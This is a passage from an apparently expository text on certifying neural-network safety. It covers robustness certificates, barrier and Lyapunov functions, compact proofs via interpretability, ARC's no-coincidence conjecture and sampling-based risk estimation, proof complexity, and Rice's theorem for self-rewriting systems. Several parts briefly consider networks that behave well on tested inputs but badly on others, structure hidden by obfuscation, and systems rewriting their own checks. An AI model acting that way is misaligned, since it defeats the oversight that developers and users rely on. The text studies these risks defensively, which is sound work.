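A robustness certificate for one photograph of a cat applies only to that photograph and its close neighbours. For 28 × 28 pixel images with brightness from 0 to 1, where each pixel may change by up to ε = 0.1, the certified region fills at most 0.2^784, or about 10^−548, of the space of possible images. Volume exaggerates how little is covered, because nearly all possible images are noise that the classifier will never receive. But Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the inputs a network will get in use usually have no precise mathematical definition.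 Engineers therefore use small regions around the training examples instead, and certifying all of these regions still doesn't cover a new photograph that falls outside them.

Even inside the region, the certificate shows only that the predicted class stays the same. If the network classifies the original cat as a dog, it may give the same wrong answer throughout the region. The region also doesn't include every harmless change. Moving a picture one pixel to the left can change some pixels from black to white, which takes it far outside a region with ε = 0.1.

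Verifiers normally start from scratch for each image and each kind of change, but they can reuse some work from earlier proofs. In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021) compute the set of values that an input region can produce at an intermediate layer. If the verifier has already proved that the rest of the network gives the right class for a set containing this one, the new proof can stop there.

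One experiment tested whether verified sets can be shared between input regions, using a classifier of handwritten digits with five layers of 100 neurons. It started with images that the verifier had already certified for ε = 0.1, then allowed arbitrary changes to a patch of 2 × 2 pixels. These changes can be far larger than ε, so the patch region isn't contained in the original one. After the first layer, however, 61% of the patch regions lay inside the sets already verified, and after the fifth layer 83% did. Sharing reduces the computation needed to cover many regions, but someone still has to choose the regions.

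Global robustness is the stronger property that any two similar inputs get similar outputs. It is a two-run property, so a prover can place two copies of the network side by side and analyze both outputs together. This doubles the number of neurons, and the input region must include every pair of similar inputs.

The trusted base also includes the semantics of the network. The proofs treat its values as real numbers, while the deployed network rounds them. Cordeiro and colleagues add that ONNX, the file format most verifiers read, has no formal semantics. Its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, only as an operator that takes an input and a filter and computes the output. Two programs can therefore read the same file and compute slightly different functions, and the certificate may be valid for only one of them.

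### Barrier functions for learned controllers

The ACAS Xu property concerns a single piece of advice, so it doesn't guarantee that two aircraft will avoid a collision. Whether they collide also depends on how they move afterwards, so a proof that they won't needs a world model, a formal description of how the environment responds to the system's actions.

Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, gives the example of a car whose neural network controls its acceleration as it follows another car at constant speed. Let p be the gap between the cars, c the speed at which it is closing and B the braking the network must apply. The distance needed to stop closing is c²/(2B). With c = 20 m/s and B = 5 m/s², that is 40 metres. Define

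h = p − c²/(2B)

With a gap of 50 metres, h is 10. While the car brakes at B or harder, p falls at rate c and c²/(2B) falls at least as fast, so h cannot decrease. If h starts positive, it stays positive until the gap stops closing. Since p is never smaller than h, the cars don't collide.

The function h is a barrier function. For a system that moves in steps, write F(x, u) for the state that follows x when the controller chooses action u, and π(x) for the action it chooses in state x. A barrier function h satisfies three conditions:

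- h(x) ≥ 0 in every starting state.
- h(x) < 0 in every unsafe state.
- If h(x) ≥ 0, then h(F(x, π(x))) ≥ 0.

These conditions make "h(x) ≥ 0" an inductive invariant. For a system that moves continuously, a sufficient replacement for the third condition is that h strictly increases over time whenever it equals 0.

In Komendantskaya's example, the one property the network must satisfy is that it brakes at B or harder whenever p > c²/(2B). Checking this is a query about the network over a region of inputs. The rule is deliberately simple, and would make a car brake even if the road ahead were clear for a kilometre. A practical rule would require hard braking only when h is close to 0.

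The boundary of this region is curved, but Marabou's queries use linear constraints. One solution is to divide the region into strips by closing speed and prove the property over a slightly larger, straight-edged area for each strip. For closing speeds from 19 to 20 m/s and B = 5 m/s², for example, the prover can show that the network brakes hard enough for every gap above 36.1 metres. This covers the whole strip because 36.1 metres is the stopping distance at 19 m/s, the shortest in that speed range.

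### Lyapunov functions and settling at a goal

Like any invariant, a barrier function cannot prove progress. To show that a system settles at a goal, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which is 0 at the goal, positive everywhere else and falls with every step:

V(F(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every x other than the goal

Suppose V and the system's behaviour are continuous, the goal is a resting state, and the states with V(x) ≤ k form a closed, bounded set on which the condition holds. Then every run that starts in this set stays in it and gets arbitrarily close to the goal.

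A Lyapunov function V resembles a ranking function, but its values don't have to be whole numbers. V can therefore keep decreasing forever, so the decrease condition proves that the system approaches the goal, but not that it reaches it. If V falls by at least a fixed amount δ at every step outside a small zone around the goal, a system starting at state x enters the zone within V(x)/δ steps.

A thermostat shows how the check becomes a query about a network. Let e be the difference between the room's temperature and the target, from −10 to 10 degrees. At each step the controller can correct the temperature by up to 1 degree, so it subtracts the following amount from e:

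π(e) = ReLU(e + 1) − ReLU(e − 1) − 1

This equals e when e is between −1 and 1, 1 when e is above that range, and −1 when e is below it. Here V(e) = |e|, which equals ReLU(e) + ReLU(−e). The controller has two neurons, and computing V takes two for the current state and two for the next, so a single six-neuron network can compute how much V falls.

The query is whether V ever falls by less than 1 when e is between 1 and 10. In that range, ReLU(e + 1) = e + 1 and ReLU(e − 1) = e − 1, so the correction is 1 and the next error is e − 1. V therefore falls by exactly 1, and the proof needs no case split. The same argument covers negative errors. Once e is between −1 and 1, the next correction removes it entirely, so the thermostat reaches its target in at most 10 steps.

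### When the certificate is itself a network

For complicated systems, a formula for h or V may not be known, so researchers train a second network to serve as the function, much as Giacobbe and colleagues did for ranking functions. A verifier then has to prove that the conditions hold at every state in the region. The query contains the controller and two copies of the learned function, one for the current state and one for the next, so if each has 100 neurons, the query has 300. If the world model isn't piecewise linear, the prover also has to enclose it between linear bounds. This is the case for a pendulum, whose motion depends on the sine of its angle.

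A learned function can be much shorter than a table. Dividing each state variable into 100 intervals gives 10,000 cells for a system with two variables and a trillion for one with six. A network avoids storing those cells, but proving that it satisfies the conditions may still require many case splits.

The 2025 tests by Isac and colleagues included 12 networks from CERSYVE, a benchmark in the 2025 competition. These networks serve as certificates for control systems and have 65 to 198 neurons each. Marabou found violations for six of the 12 queries, so a trained certificate can't be trusted until someone verifies it. The other six queries had no violation. Marabou produced proofs for five of them and ran out of its 2 GB of memory on the sixth.

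On the 11 queries it solved, Marabou averaged 87 seconds without proof minimization and 105 seconds with it. The minimized proofs still averaged more than 51,000 vectors, although each network had fewer than 200 neurons. As with inductive invariants, a compact function can need a far larger proof that it works.

A complete argument must also connect the network to the physical system. Komendantskaya divides it into three lemmas. The first states that the network satisfies its property. The second covers conversion between physical quantities and the network's scale, since the car's network may receive distances as numbers between −1 and 1 rather than in metres. The third states that any controller with this property keeps the whole system safe. A neural network verifier can prove the first lemma, but the third involves differential equations and needs a different kind of prover. Vehicle is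 a language designed to link the two kinds of prover. When Komendantskaya described it, it connected only to the network verifier Marabou and the general-purpose proof assistant Agda.

Even if all three lemmas have machine-checked proofs, the world model remains an assumption. The car's proof assumes braking at 5 m/s². On a wet road where the car can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs a gap of 100 metres instead of 40 when closing at 20 m/s, but a certificate that a checker correctly accepted would allow it to follow at 50 metres.

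## Explanations of a network's structure used as certificates

The verifiers in the previous section split a network into cases neuron by neuron, without using any account of what the network has learned to do. Mechanistic interpretability aims to provide one by working out from a trained network's weights which algorithm it runs. A prover who knows the algorithm may be able to cover many inputs with one argument, much as an invariant covers runs of every length.

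Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced this use of interpretability in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are only 64^4 possible inputs (about 16.8 million), so they could test them all and compare every bound they proved with the networks' true accuracy. On average, the networks got 99.92% of the inputs right.

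Gross and colleagues certify that a network's accuracy over all inputs is at least some number b. Their proof has two parts. One is a theorem that, for every network with a given architecture, a certain program never outputs a number above the network's true accuracy. The other is a record of that program running on one network's weights and outputting b. The theorem is short compared with the record, so they measure a proof's length by the number of floating-point operations (such as additions and multiplications) the program performs.

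### What the networks had learned

Each network gives every number in the sequence an attention weight. It then scores the 64 possible answers, mostly by using these weights to average the four numbers' contributions. Gross and colleagues found that a number's attention weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 whenever the number rises by 1, and that nearly every number contributes most to its own score. In the sequence 20, 31, 7, 30, the number 31 gets about 77% of the attention and 30 gets almost all the rest, so the network answers 31.

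The order of the numbers hardly matters. Removing the part of the attention calculation that depends on order changed average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993. Interpretability researchers often rely on experiments like this, but such experiments don't prove anything about the worst case. A proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out takes its most damaging possible value.

### Three numbers instead of four

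The simplest proof that uses this structure shows that sequences with at most three different numbers settle all the others. Take the sequence 50, 20, 7, 30 and any wrong answer, say 49. For each number x in the sequence, let g(x) be how strongly x favours 49 over 50, multiplied by x's attention weight. If we ignore order, the network prefers 50 to 49 exactly when

g(50) + g(20) + g(7) + g(30) < 0

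Suppose the checker has already confirmed that the network gets 50, 20, 20, 30 and 50, 7, 7, 30 right. Then

g(50) + 2g(20) + g(30) < 0

g(50) + 2g(7) + g(30) < 0

Averaging these two inequalities gives the one we need. The last number has to stay the same throughout because the network uses it to set the attention weights. The proof accounts for order by using the worst arrangement of each sequence.

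There are only 64³, or 262,144, ways to choose three numbers. Adding a fifth number would multiply the number of possible sequences by 64, but the proof would only have to cover a few more ways of repeating the same three numbers. The proof is called cubic because the number of operations it takes grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, here 64. It takes about 2^25 operations (34 million), whereas trying every input takes about 2^47 (140 trillion). Part of the saving comes from multiplying the weight matrices together once, in advance, so the program doesn't have to run the whole network on each case.

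The cubic proof gives an average lower bound of 0.9531 on accuracy. That bound allows for about 787,000 failures among the 16.8 million sequences, but the networks actually fail on about 13,000. If a network gets one of the three-number sequences wrong, the proof no longer covers the larger set of sequences that rely on it.

### Cheaper proofs and weaker bounds

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, 100 of which run in less than cubic time. Those 100 check two numbers at a time and use the worst-case value for the third.

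| Proof | Operations | Average bound on accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.9531 | 2^14 |
| Best sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, attention simplified | 2^22 | 0.675 | 2^12 |
| Sub-cubic, attention simplified further | 2^21 | 0.316 | 2^12 |

The last column counts the values someone would still have to look up to describe the network fully, if the proof assumes the right structure. Trying every input assumes no structure, so the count is 64 scores for each of 2^24 inputs, or 2^30. Shorter proofs generally leave fewer values unexplained, which is the paper's evidence that compact proofs depend on understanding.

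Sub-cubic proofs lose accuracy because the worst cases for different parts of the network may be incompatible. Suppose one part contributes 10y and another contributes z − 10y, where y is 0 or 1 and z is between 0 and 1. The total is z, so it's never negative. But if a proof takes the minimum of each part separately, it uses y = 0 for the first part and y = 1 for the second, and concludes only that the total is at least −10. The remedy is to take the second part's average over z, ½ − 10y, and move it into the first part. The first part is then always ½, the second becomes z − ½, and the two minimums add up to 0. This trick alone raised the best sub-cubic bound from 0.349 to 0.702.

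All these bounds are sound, but the method sacrifices tightness to keep the certificates short. A proof that gives a bound of 0.702 doesn't establish that the network is correct on about 5 million sequences, even though it gets most of them right. Such a bound would be far too weak for a safety claim of the form "no input does harm".

### Why small errors ruin the bound

The explanation "attend to larger numbers" describes almost all of these networks' attention. Measured by singular values, that pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. A proof can therefore keep the main pattern and bound everything else. But the attention table is a product of several weight matrices, and it would take less computation to simplify each matrix separately, without multiplying them.

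When Gross and colleagues tried this, the error in each matrix was small, but the bound they could prove on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting bound on accuracy was worthless.

Suppose an error passes through four steps, and each output in a step is the sum of 32 incoming errors, some added and some subtracted. If the signs always line up so that nothing cancels, the error grows by a factor of 32 per step and ends up about a million times larger. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel, and the typical growth is √32 per step, or 1,024 overall. The worst case is therefore about a thousand times the typical case after four steps, and about a million times after eight.

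Multiplying out the matrices would show that the errors cancel, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that multiplication. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. The only reason anyone could write down is that nothing makes the errors' signs agree.

Among proofs of similar length, bounds also tended to be tighter for networks whose attention followed the main pattern more closely. The relationship is loose. Even in the proof strategy where it was clearest, how closely attention followed the pattern accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness between networks.

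### Larger networks

The original experiments covered another 604 transformers, which found the largest number in sequences of other lengths. All the networks had a single layer and no multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the feed-forward parts that make up much of a normal language model.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recommend compact proofs as a way to compare explanations of a network. The field needs such a method because two research groups had published contradictory explanations of the same small network. A checker could be used to measure how tight a bound each explanation yields and how much computation that takes. But they report that nobody knows how to apply the method to much larger models and still get informative bounds.

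*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) handles larger networks by proving only that a simplified version of an image classifier agrees with the original near particular inputs. The method selects the components that seem to produce some behaviour, fixes the rest at constant values, and runs this subnetwork beside the full network on the same input. A verifier then has to prove that the two outputs differ by at most δ for every input in a region. Subnetworks chosen by testing sample inputs could stop agreeing with the full network after tiny changes to the input.

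If the outputs of the subnetwork and the full network never differ by more than δ, then adding δ to an upper limit on the subnetwork's output gives an upper limit for the full network. Proving that the outputs stay this close requires analysing both networks, so this approach saves work only when several later proofs can reuse the result.

Finding the smallest suitable subnetwork is also hard. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, a network computes the exclusive-or of several signals, and the result always equals x₂. The three signals x₂, x₁ and x₁ are enough to reproduce it, because the two copies of x₁ cancel. If any one of the three is removed, the result no longer always equals x₂, so a search that removes one signal at a time would stop with all three, even though x₂ alone is enough.

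In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) verify explanations of language models. Researchers often explain these models with a stand-in, a simpler network that imitates one layer and whose active units have readable labels such as "pathogen". Ladner and Althoff prove limits on how much a stand-in's output can differ from the real layer's for inputs near a given sentence. Most of their results concern GPT-2, whose layers pass on 768 numbers per token, but they also verified stand-ins for Llama 3.2 1B.

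The gaps were substantial in every layer of GPT-2 and grew in later layers. Ladner and Althoff cut the proven gap by about 90% for one stand-in for the sixth layer by retraining it with verification in mind. Even then, they could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 most active features that they would stay in the top 20 when synonyms replaced words in the sentence. GPT-2's own sensitivity to synonyms may partly explain this, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time.

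They have not verified a whole language model, which would require showing that every possible output of one block falls inside the region already verified for the next. For the sixth-layer stand-in, the verified region is about five times too small. Passing the ranges forward through the model instead makes them too wide to be useful, because errors again accumulate.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

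If worst-case assumptions make the bound too loose to be useful, one alternative is a heuristic argument. Such an argument treats quantities as independent until someone points out a reason they aren't, and it can be wrong. In the four-step calculation, one could estimate the final error at about a thousand instead of a million, because nothing suggests that the signs will line up.

The Alignment Research Center, which funded Gross and colleagues' project, wants to build explanations of neural networks from arguments like this. Its hope is based on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. The center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns the idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

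The circuits are reversible (every gate can be undone) and map 3n input bits to 3n output bits. A circuit C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

For most circuits, this would be a very unlikely coincidence. With n = 20, about 1.1 trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit shuffles inputs as though at random, each of these has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so about a million of them should. The chance that none do is about e^(−2^n), which for n = 20 is around 1 in 10^455,000.

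Some circuits do have the property, for obvious reasons. A circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, so its output can never end in n zeros. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some such reason, and that the reason can be written down briefly. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time verifier V that reads a circuit and an advice string and satisfies two conditions:

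- If C has property P, V accepts C with some advice string whose length is polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no advice string.

The Alignment Research Center first considered a simpler property, that a circuit with one output bit always outputs 1. But V could test that without advice, by running the circuit on a few random inputs and accepting if every output was 1. Sampling works much less well for property P, because even a million violations would be rare among a trillion inputs.

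### What the verifier may get wrong

Changing 99% to 100%, so that V never accepts a circuit without property P, would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. The advice string would then be a compact proof of P, and P is as hard to prove as any coNP claim. To see why, take an ordinary circuit C that reads n bits and has one output wire. Build a reversible circuit C′ that reads three n-bit strings:

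C′(x, y, z) = (x, y, z) if C(x) = 1

C′(x, y, z) = (x, y, z̄) if C(x) = 0

Here z̄ is z with every bit flipped. C′ is reversible because x passes through unchanged, so applying C′ again restores z. If an input ends in n zeros, z is all zeros, and the output ends in n zeros exactly when C(x) = 1. C′ therefore has property P exactly when no x makes C output 1, which is to say when C is unsatisfiable. (The Center's footnote has "satisfiable" here, which is a slip.)

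For the 40-bit circuit from the first section, C′ has 120 wires and has property P exactly when the harmful wire never switches on. In that case, V has to accept C′ with some advice. But V could accept every circuit with the form of C′, harmful or not, and still meet its requirements, because random reversible circuits almost never have that form. A safety engineer would then learn nothing about the 40-bit circuit from V's verdict.

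The Alignment Research Center gives a case where V would probably have to make mistakes. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Then only 2^n different cases matter, and each has a 1 in 2^n chance of violating P, so the circuit has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every such circuit that has P. We know of no quick way to tell these circuits from the other 63%, so V will presumably accept many of those as well.

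The proofs by Gross and colleagues are sound but sacrifice tightness. The conjecture does not guarantee soundness on individual circuits, because its 99% condition applies only to randomly drawn ones. The condition gives no guarantee for a trained network, or for a circuit that an adversary has designed to look as if it had a good reason to be safe.

### Doubts about the conjecture

Many true statements seem to have no explanation shorter than checking them. If a small program stops after exactly 100 steps, there may be no shorter way to explain why than to run it. Skeptics expect the same of some circuits with property P. They doubt that replacing proofs with heuristic arguments will help, since any fixed language for giving reasons may leave some reasons out.

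The reply is that a program stopping after 100 steps isn't much of a coincidence, because there are many small programs and some must stop at that point. Property P, by contrast, is so improbable that not even one circuit should have it by chance. In the distribution that the Alignment Research Center suggests, a random circuit has n² layers of n gates. For n = 20, there are at most about 2^231,000 such circuits, and each would have property P by chance with probability about 2^(−1,500,000).

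This reply makes it likely that every circuit with property P has it for a reason, but it doesn't show that the reason is short. Some circuits might have the property because of a structure too intricate for any polynomial-length string to describe. The calculation, which treats every circuit as a random shuffle, can't rule this out.

The gap between 99% and 100% may also be smaller than it looks. Given a further assumption about how certain transformations act on random circuits, we can run V on both a circuit and a transformed copy, and accept the circuit only if V accepts both. Repeating this reduces the share of random circuits wrongly accepted to any fixed level above zero, although the advice gets longer each time. The conjecture would then be close to NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false.

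Nobody is likely to settle the conjecture soon, since disproving it would also prove that NP and coNP differ. If it is true, the Alignment Research Center thinks it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out any circuit having property P by luck.

### Estimates that compete with sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center turned to a more practical goal, which *Competing with sampling* describes. The Center tries to estimate the probability of a harmful output at least as well as someone who runs the network on random inputs, rather than determine whether such an output is possible.

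Sampling is slow when the harm is rare. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If an explanation of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of meeting all three is 10^−18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes around 3 million samples, while observing all three conditions together would take around 10^18.

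The general claim is the matching sampling principle. Split a network's input into a context c and a remainder x. The task is to estimate the network's average output over all x, for a given c. The principle states that for every architecture there is an estimator that can do this for any weights, given a suitable explanation no longer than a constant multiple of the number of weights. For any tolerance ε, the estimator must satisfy three conditions:

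- It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Averaged over random contexts, its squared error is no greater than that of averaging 1/ε² random samples.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it never assumes that inputs it hasn't examined behave like those it has.

The contexts prevent the explanation from simply containing the answer. If there were only one average to estimate, the explanation could just be that number, but a short explanation can't list the answers for every context.

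"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but the Center gives an example. Suppose the only information about a network is a rough argument that its average output is 0. An estimator then runs the network on 100 of the 2^n inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2^n, because it keeps the estimate of 0 for the other inputs unless there is a reason to change it. The difference matters if a network might behave well on the inputs that people test and badly on others.

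The explanation in this scheme is not a certificate in the sense used so far, because the estimator doesn't have to check it. The Alignment Research Center accepts this partly because some facts about a network can't be verified briefly. For example, if a training procedure tries a huge number of random settings and keeps the one with the strangest average output, somebody who watched can report this but can't prove it concisely from the final weights. An estimator that did check its explanation would take longer by a factor equal to the number of weights, which is a billion for a network with a billion weights, and the Center doesn't expect this to be feasible in practice.

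The clearest successes so far involve networks with random weights. For MLPs, the Alignment Research Center's method starts with the statistics of the inputs (averages, variances and correlations among several variables) and calculates approximate statistics for each layer in turn. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent account by one of the Center's researchers, reports that this estimator is more efficient than sampling when averaged over random weights. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure that the explanation has to describe. The same account says the Center doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

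A network's structure may also be hard to recover from its finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond what the program outputs. If a network were scrambled this way, no efficient analysis of its weights would reveal its structure. The Alignment Research Center therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it appears. Anyone who relied on the resulting estimate would have to trust that record, so the training process would become part of the trusted base.

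## Why some universal claims may have no short proof

A claim can cover an enormous number of cases and still have a compact certificate. For example, "229 is prime" means that no whole number from 2 to 228 divides 229. Trying the candidates one by one is easy here, but for a 300-digit prime it would take about 10^150 divisions, even stopping at the square root. In 1975 Vaughan Pratt found a much shorter kind of proof that works for every prime.

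Pratt's certificate for 229 consists of the number 6 and the factorization 228 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 19. The checker divides four powers of 6 by 229. The remainder is 1 for 6^228, but 228 for 6^114, 134 for 6^76 and 165 for 6^12 (the last three exponents are 228 divided by 2, 3 and 19). These results imply that no lower positive power of 6 leaves remainder 1. The first 228 powers therefore leave different remainders, which must be the numbers from 1 to 228. Multiplying any of these numbers by 6 enough times gives remainder 1, which would be impossible if the number shared a factor with 229. So 229 is prime.

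The certificate also has to prove that 2, 3 and 19 are prime, using smaller certificates of the same kind. Otherwise a prover could pass off 85, which is 5 × 17, as a prime by submitting the number 4 and claiming that 84 = 6 × 14 is a prime factorization. The whole certificate for a b-bit number takes roughly b² bits, or about 125 KB for a 300-digit number. Finding the certificate can be hard because the prover has to factor the number just below the prime, but the checker doesn't have to factor anything.

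Pratt's certificate works because prime numbers have a property that other numbers lack and that a checker can test quickly. Harmless circuits may share no such property.

### Short proofs for every tautology

A tautology is a formula that is true whatever truth values its variables take, such as "p or not p". The claim that the 40-bit circuit from the first section never switches on its harmful wire is also a tautology when written as a formula with one variable for each input bit and each gate.

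Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, asked whether any proof system has a short proof of every tautology. Their definition of a proof system is very broad. The survey *Complexity of Propositional Proofs* states it as any polynomial-time checker that accepts at least one proof of each tautology and no proof of anything else. The proofs are "short" if the shortest proof of each tautology is no longer than one fixed polynomial in the length of the formula.

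A proof system in which every tautology has a short proof exists exactly when NP = coNP. If there were such a system, its proofs would be compact certificates, so recognizing tautologies would be in NP. Every coNP problem can be translated quickly into recognizing tautologies, so NP and coNP would be the same. Conversely, if NP = coNP, every tautology has a compact certificate of some kind, and the program that checks those certificates is itself a proof system.

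Using a richer logic does not avoid this result. Krajíček (2019) points out in *The Cook-Reckhow definition* that the definition covers textbook logic, calculations with polynomials or inequalities, and even set theory, where the proof of a formula is a set-theoretic proof that it is a tautology. Cook and Reckhow conjectured that no conventional system has short proofs of all tautologies.

The theorem, though, concerns infinite families of formulas in a fixed proof system. Any single tautology has a short proof in some system, because someone could add it as an axiom. Saying that a single safety claim has no short proof therefore makes sense only after specifying which steps the checker accepts.

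### Twenty pigeons and nineteen holes

The pigeonhole principle shows how much the choice of proof steps can matter. If 20 pigeons sit in 19 holes, some hole contains at least two pigeons. To check this with a SAT solver, let p(i, j) mean that pigeon i is in hole j. Twenty clauses require each pigeon to be in a hole, and another 3,610 forbid any two pigeons from sharing a hole. The principle holds here if these 3,630 clauses cannot all be true at once.

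Resolution, the rule that combines two clauses into a third, can always derive the contradiction in the pigeonhole formulas. Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that the length of even the shortest such proofs grows at least exponentially with the number of pigeons. This result doesn't depend on NP and coNP being different, and a better method of searching for resolution proofs can't avoid it.

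Cook and Reckhow had already found short proofs in a system that also allows abbreviations. Their idea is to remove one pigeon and one hole at a time. Take out the last pigeon and the last hole, and if some other pigeon was in that hole, move it to wherever the last pigeon was. In symbols, the new arrangement is

q(i, j) = p(i, j) or (p(i, 19) and p(20, j))

If no two of the 20 pigeons share a hole, then no two of the remaining 19 do either. After 18 rounds, only one hole is left for two pigeons, which is a contradiction. The whole proof needs only 2,280 abbreviations. Each definition mentions three variables from the previous round, so without abbreviations the last one would contain 3^18, or about 387 million, occurrences of the original variables. Buss (1987), in *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle*, later found polynomial-size proofs in ordinary textbook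 logic without abbreviations, by formalizing an argument that counts the pigeons.

Lower bounds for these stronger systems are much harder to prove. According to the survey *Algebraic Proof Complexity* (2016), a lower bound for textbook logic would be a breakthrough, even though it wouldn't show that NP and coNP differ.

Krajíček describes some claims that resemble safety claims and may be hard to prove even in strong proof systems. Suppose a function g turns 40 bits into 80 bits, and b is a string it never outputs. The claim is that g(x) ≠ b for every x. Since g has at most 2^40 outputs among 2^80 possible strings, a randomly chosen b almost certainly satisfies this claim. Similarly, counting could make it overwhelmingly likely that a model never outputs a particular forbidden string, yet there may be no known proof shorter than trying every input.

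### Proofs measured in petabytes

Mathematicians have already needed some very long proofs. Heule's *Schur Number Five* (2017) concerns splitting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on into five groups so that no group contains a, b and a + b, where a and b may be equal. This is possible up to 160 but not up to 161. A valid split of the first 160 numbers fits in about 60 bytes, and anyone can check it in moments. The proof that no valid split exists for 161 takes over two petabytes even when compressed. It is still far shorter than a list of all possible splits, of which there are about 10^112. According to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019), checking the proof took about 36 years of processor time.

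Compressing a proof saves storage but can add work for whoever checks it. *Computer generated math proof is largest ever at 200 terabytes* (2016) describes a similar proof about Pythagorean triples, with a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can reconstruct the full 200 terabytes. The recipient then has to reconstruct the proof as well as check it. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026) describes a checker that reads a proof as the solver produces it, so its memory use depends on how many clauses are live at once, not on the file size. Checking time still grows with the proof. On one 276 MB certificate, the checker also used about 15 times as much processor time as the fastest verified checker in the comparison.

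Nobody has shown that these results lack shorter proofs. Somebody might find an argument about sums that settles the case of 161 in a few pages, just as Cook and Reckhow found a short proof of the pigeonhole principle.

### From one input to many turns

So far the claims have had one "for all", which ranges over inputs. An AI example is "whatever email arrives, the assistant's reply never contains the user's password." With x for the email and Safe for a quick test of the assistant's behaviour, the claim is

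∀x Safe(x)

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves that checking whether a policy is safe on every input is coNP-complete, and presents this as one of five "pillars of impossibility" for alignment. The result is much weaker than that label suggests. If P ≠ NP, any method that decides the question for all policies must be slow on some policies, but a policy that always answers "no" may still have a one-line proof of safety.

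Fixing part of the input doesn't remove the difficulty. For example, a company might claim that its model refuses a certain request whenever the account belongs to a child, whatever else the message contains. *Certification with an NP Oracle* (2022) shows that checking whether a given set of input bits determines a circuit's output is also coNP-complete. If the set is empty, the claim is that the output never changes.

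Claims become harder to prove when the system has a choice of replies. A clinic might give its assistant a list of rules and want to know that they never conflict, meaning that for every message x, at least one reply y obeys them all.

∀x ∃y Obeys(x, y)

This form belongs to Π2, which reverses the quantifier order of the class Σ2 from the section on invariants. One email can demonstrate a password leak, but a conflict between rules may have no short demonstration, because it requires showing that every possible reply breaks a rule. The builder can make the claim easier by supplying a fixed method r for choosing replies. The claim is then that r(x) obeys the rules for every x, which is back in coNP if r is a short program. If the reply "Please call the clinic" always obeys the rules, r can return it every time and the proof is trivial.

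Now let the choices alternate over many turns. Suppose an AI system manages a power grid. The claim is that whatever faults and changes in demand occur over the next 50 steps, the system can always respond so that no line overloads:

∀x₁ ∃y₁ ∀x₂ ∃y₂ … ∀x₅₀ ∃y₅₀ NoOverload

When the number of turns can grow with the problem, deciding such claims is PSPACE-complete. A strategy for the grid would be a certificate, but with ten possible events at each of 50 steps, a table would need entries for up to 10^50 histories. A short program could replace the table. Once the controller is fixed, a sequence of 50 events is one long input, and the claim is in coNP again.

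Checking a claim about a fixed controller that runs without a time limit is the PSPACE problem from the section on invariants. The controller might contain an 80-bit counter and cause an overload only when the counter is full. The overload can happen, but the run that leads to it is too long to write out. Adding a deadline that is not exponentially long excludes such runs and puts the claim back in coNP.

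### Programs with unlimited memory

If programs can use unlimited memory, Rice's theorem applies to every property of what they compute that some programs have and others don't. No procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property.

Suppose a coding agent can write and run programs of any size, and the claim is that it never sends private data to an outside server. For any program P that sends nothing itself, someone could build an agent that runs P and then, if P stops, sends the data. This agent is safe exactly when P runs forever. A procedure that could recognize safe agents would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

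For any fixed, sound checker, some safe programs have no certificate of any length. If every safe program had a certificate the checker accepted, a computer could decide whether any program is safe by alternating between searching for a harmful run and searching for an acceptable certificate, because one of the searches would eventually succeed. But no algorithm can decide safety for all programs.

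*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) acknowledges that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of the code itself. A checker can easily confirm that a program contains no instruction that opens a network connection, and a builder can use this restriction to guarantee that the program never sends private data over the network. Type-safe languages use restrictions on code in much the same way.

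Gumbau Mezquita also applies the theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it will still be safe after its next rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only narrow systems, meaning those that no longer change what they compute, can be certified as permanently safe. But a system could refuse to install any new version that lacks an accepted certificate. "The running version has an accepted certificate" would then be an inductive invariant, as long as the rewrites could not alter the installer or checker. The system would also reject some safe improvements, which Gumbau Mezquita expects of any such containment scheme.

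### Models with a fixed context window

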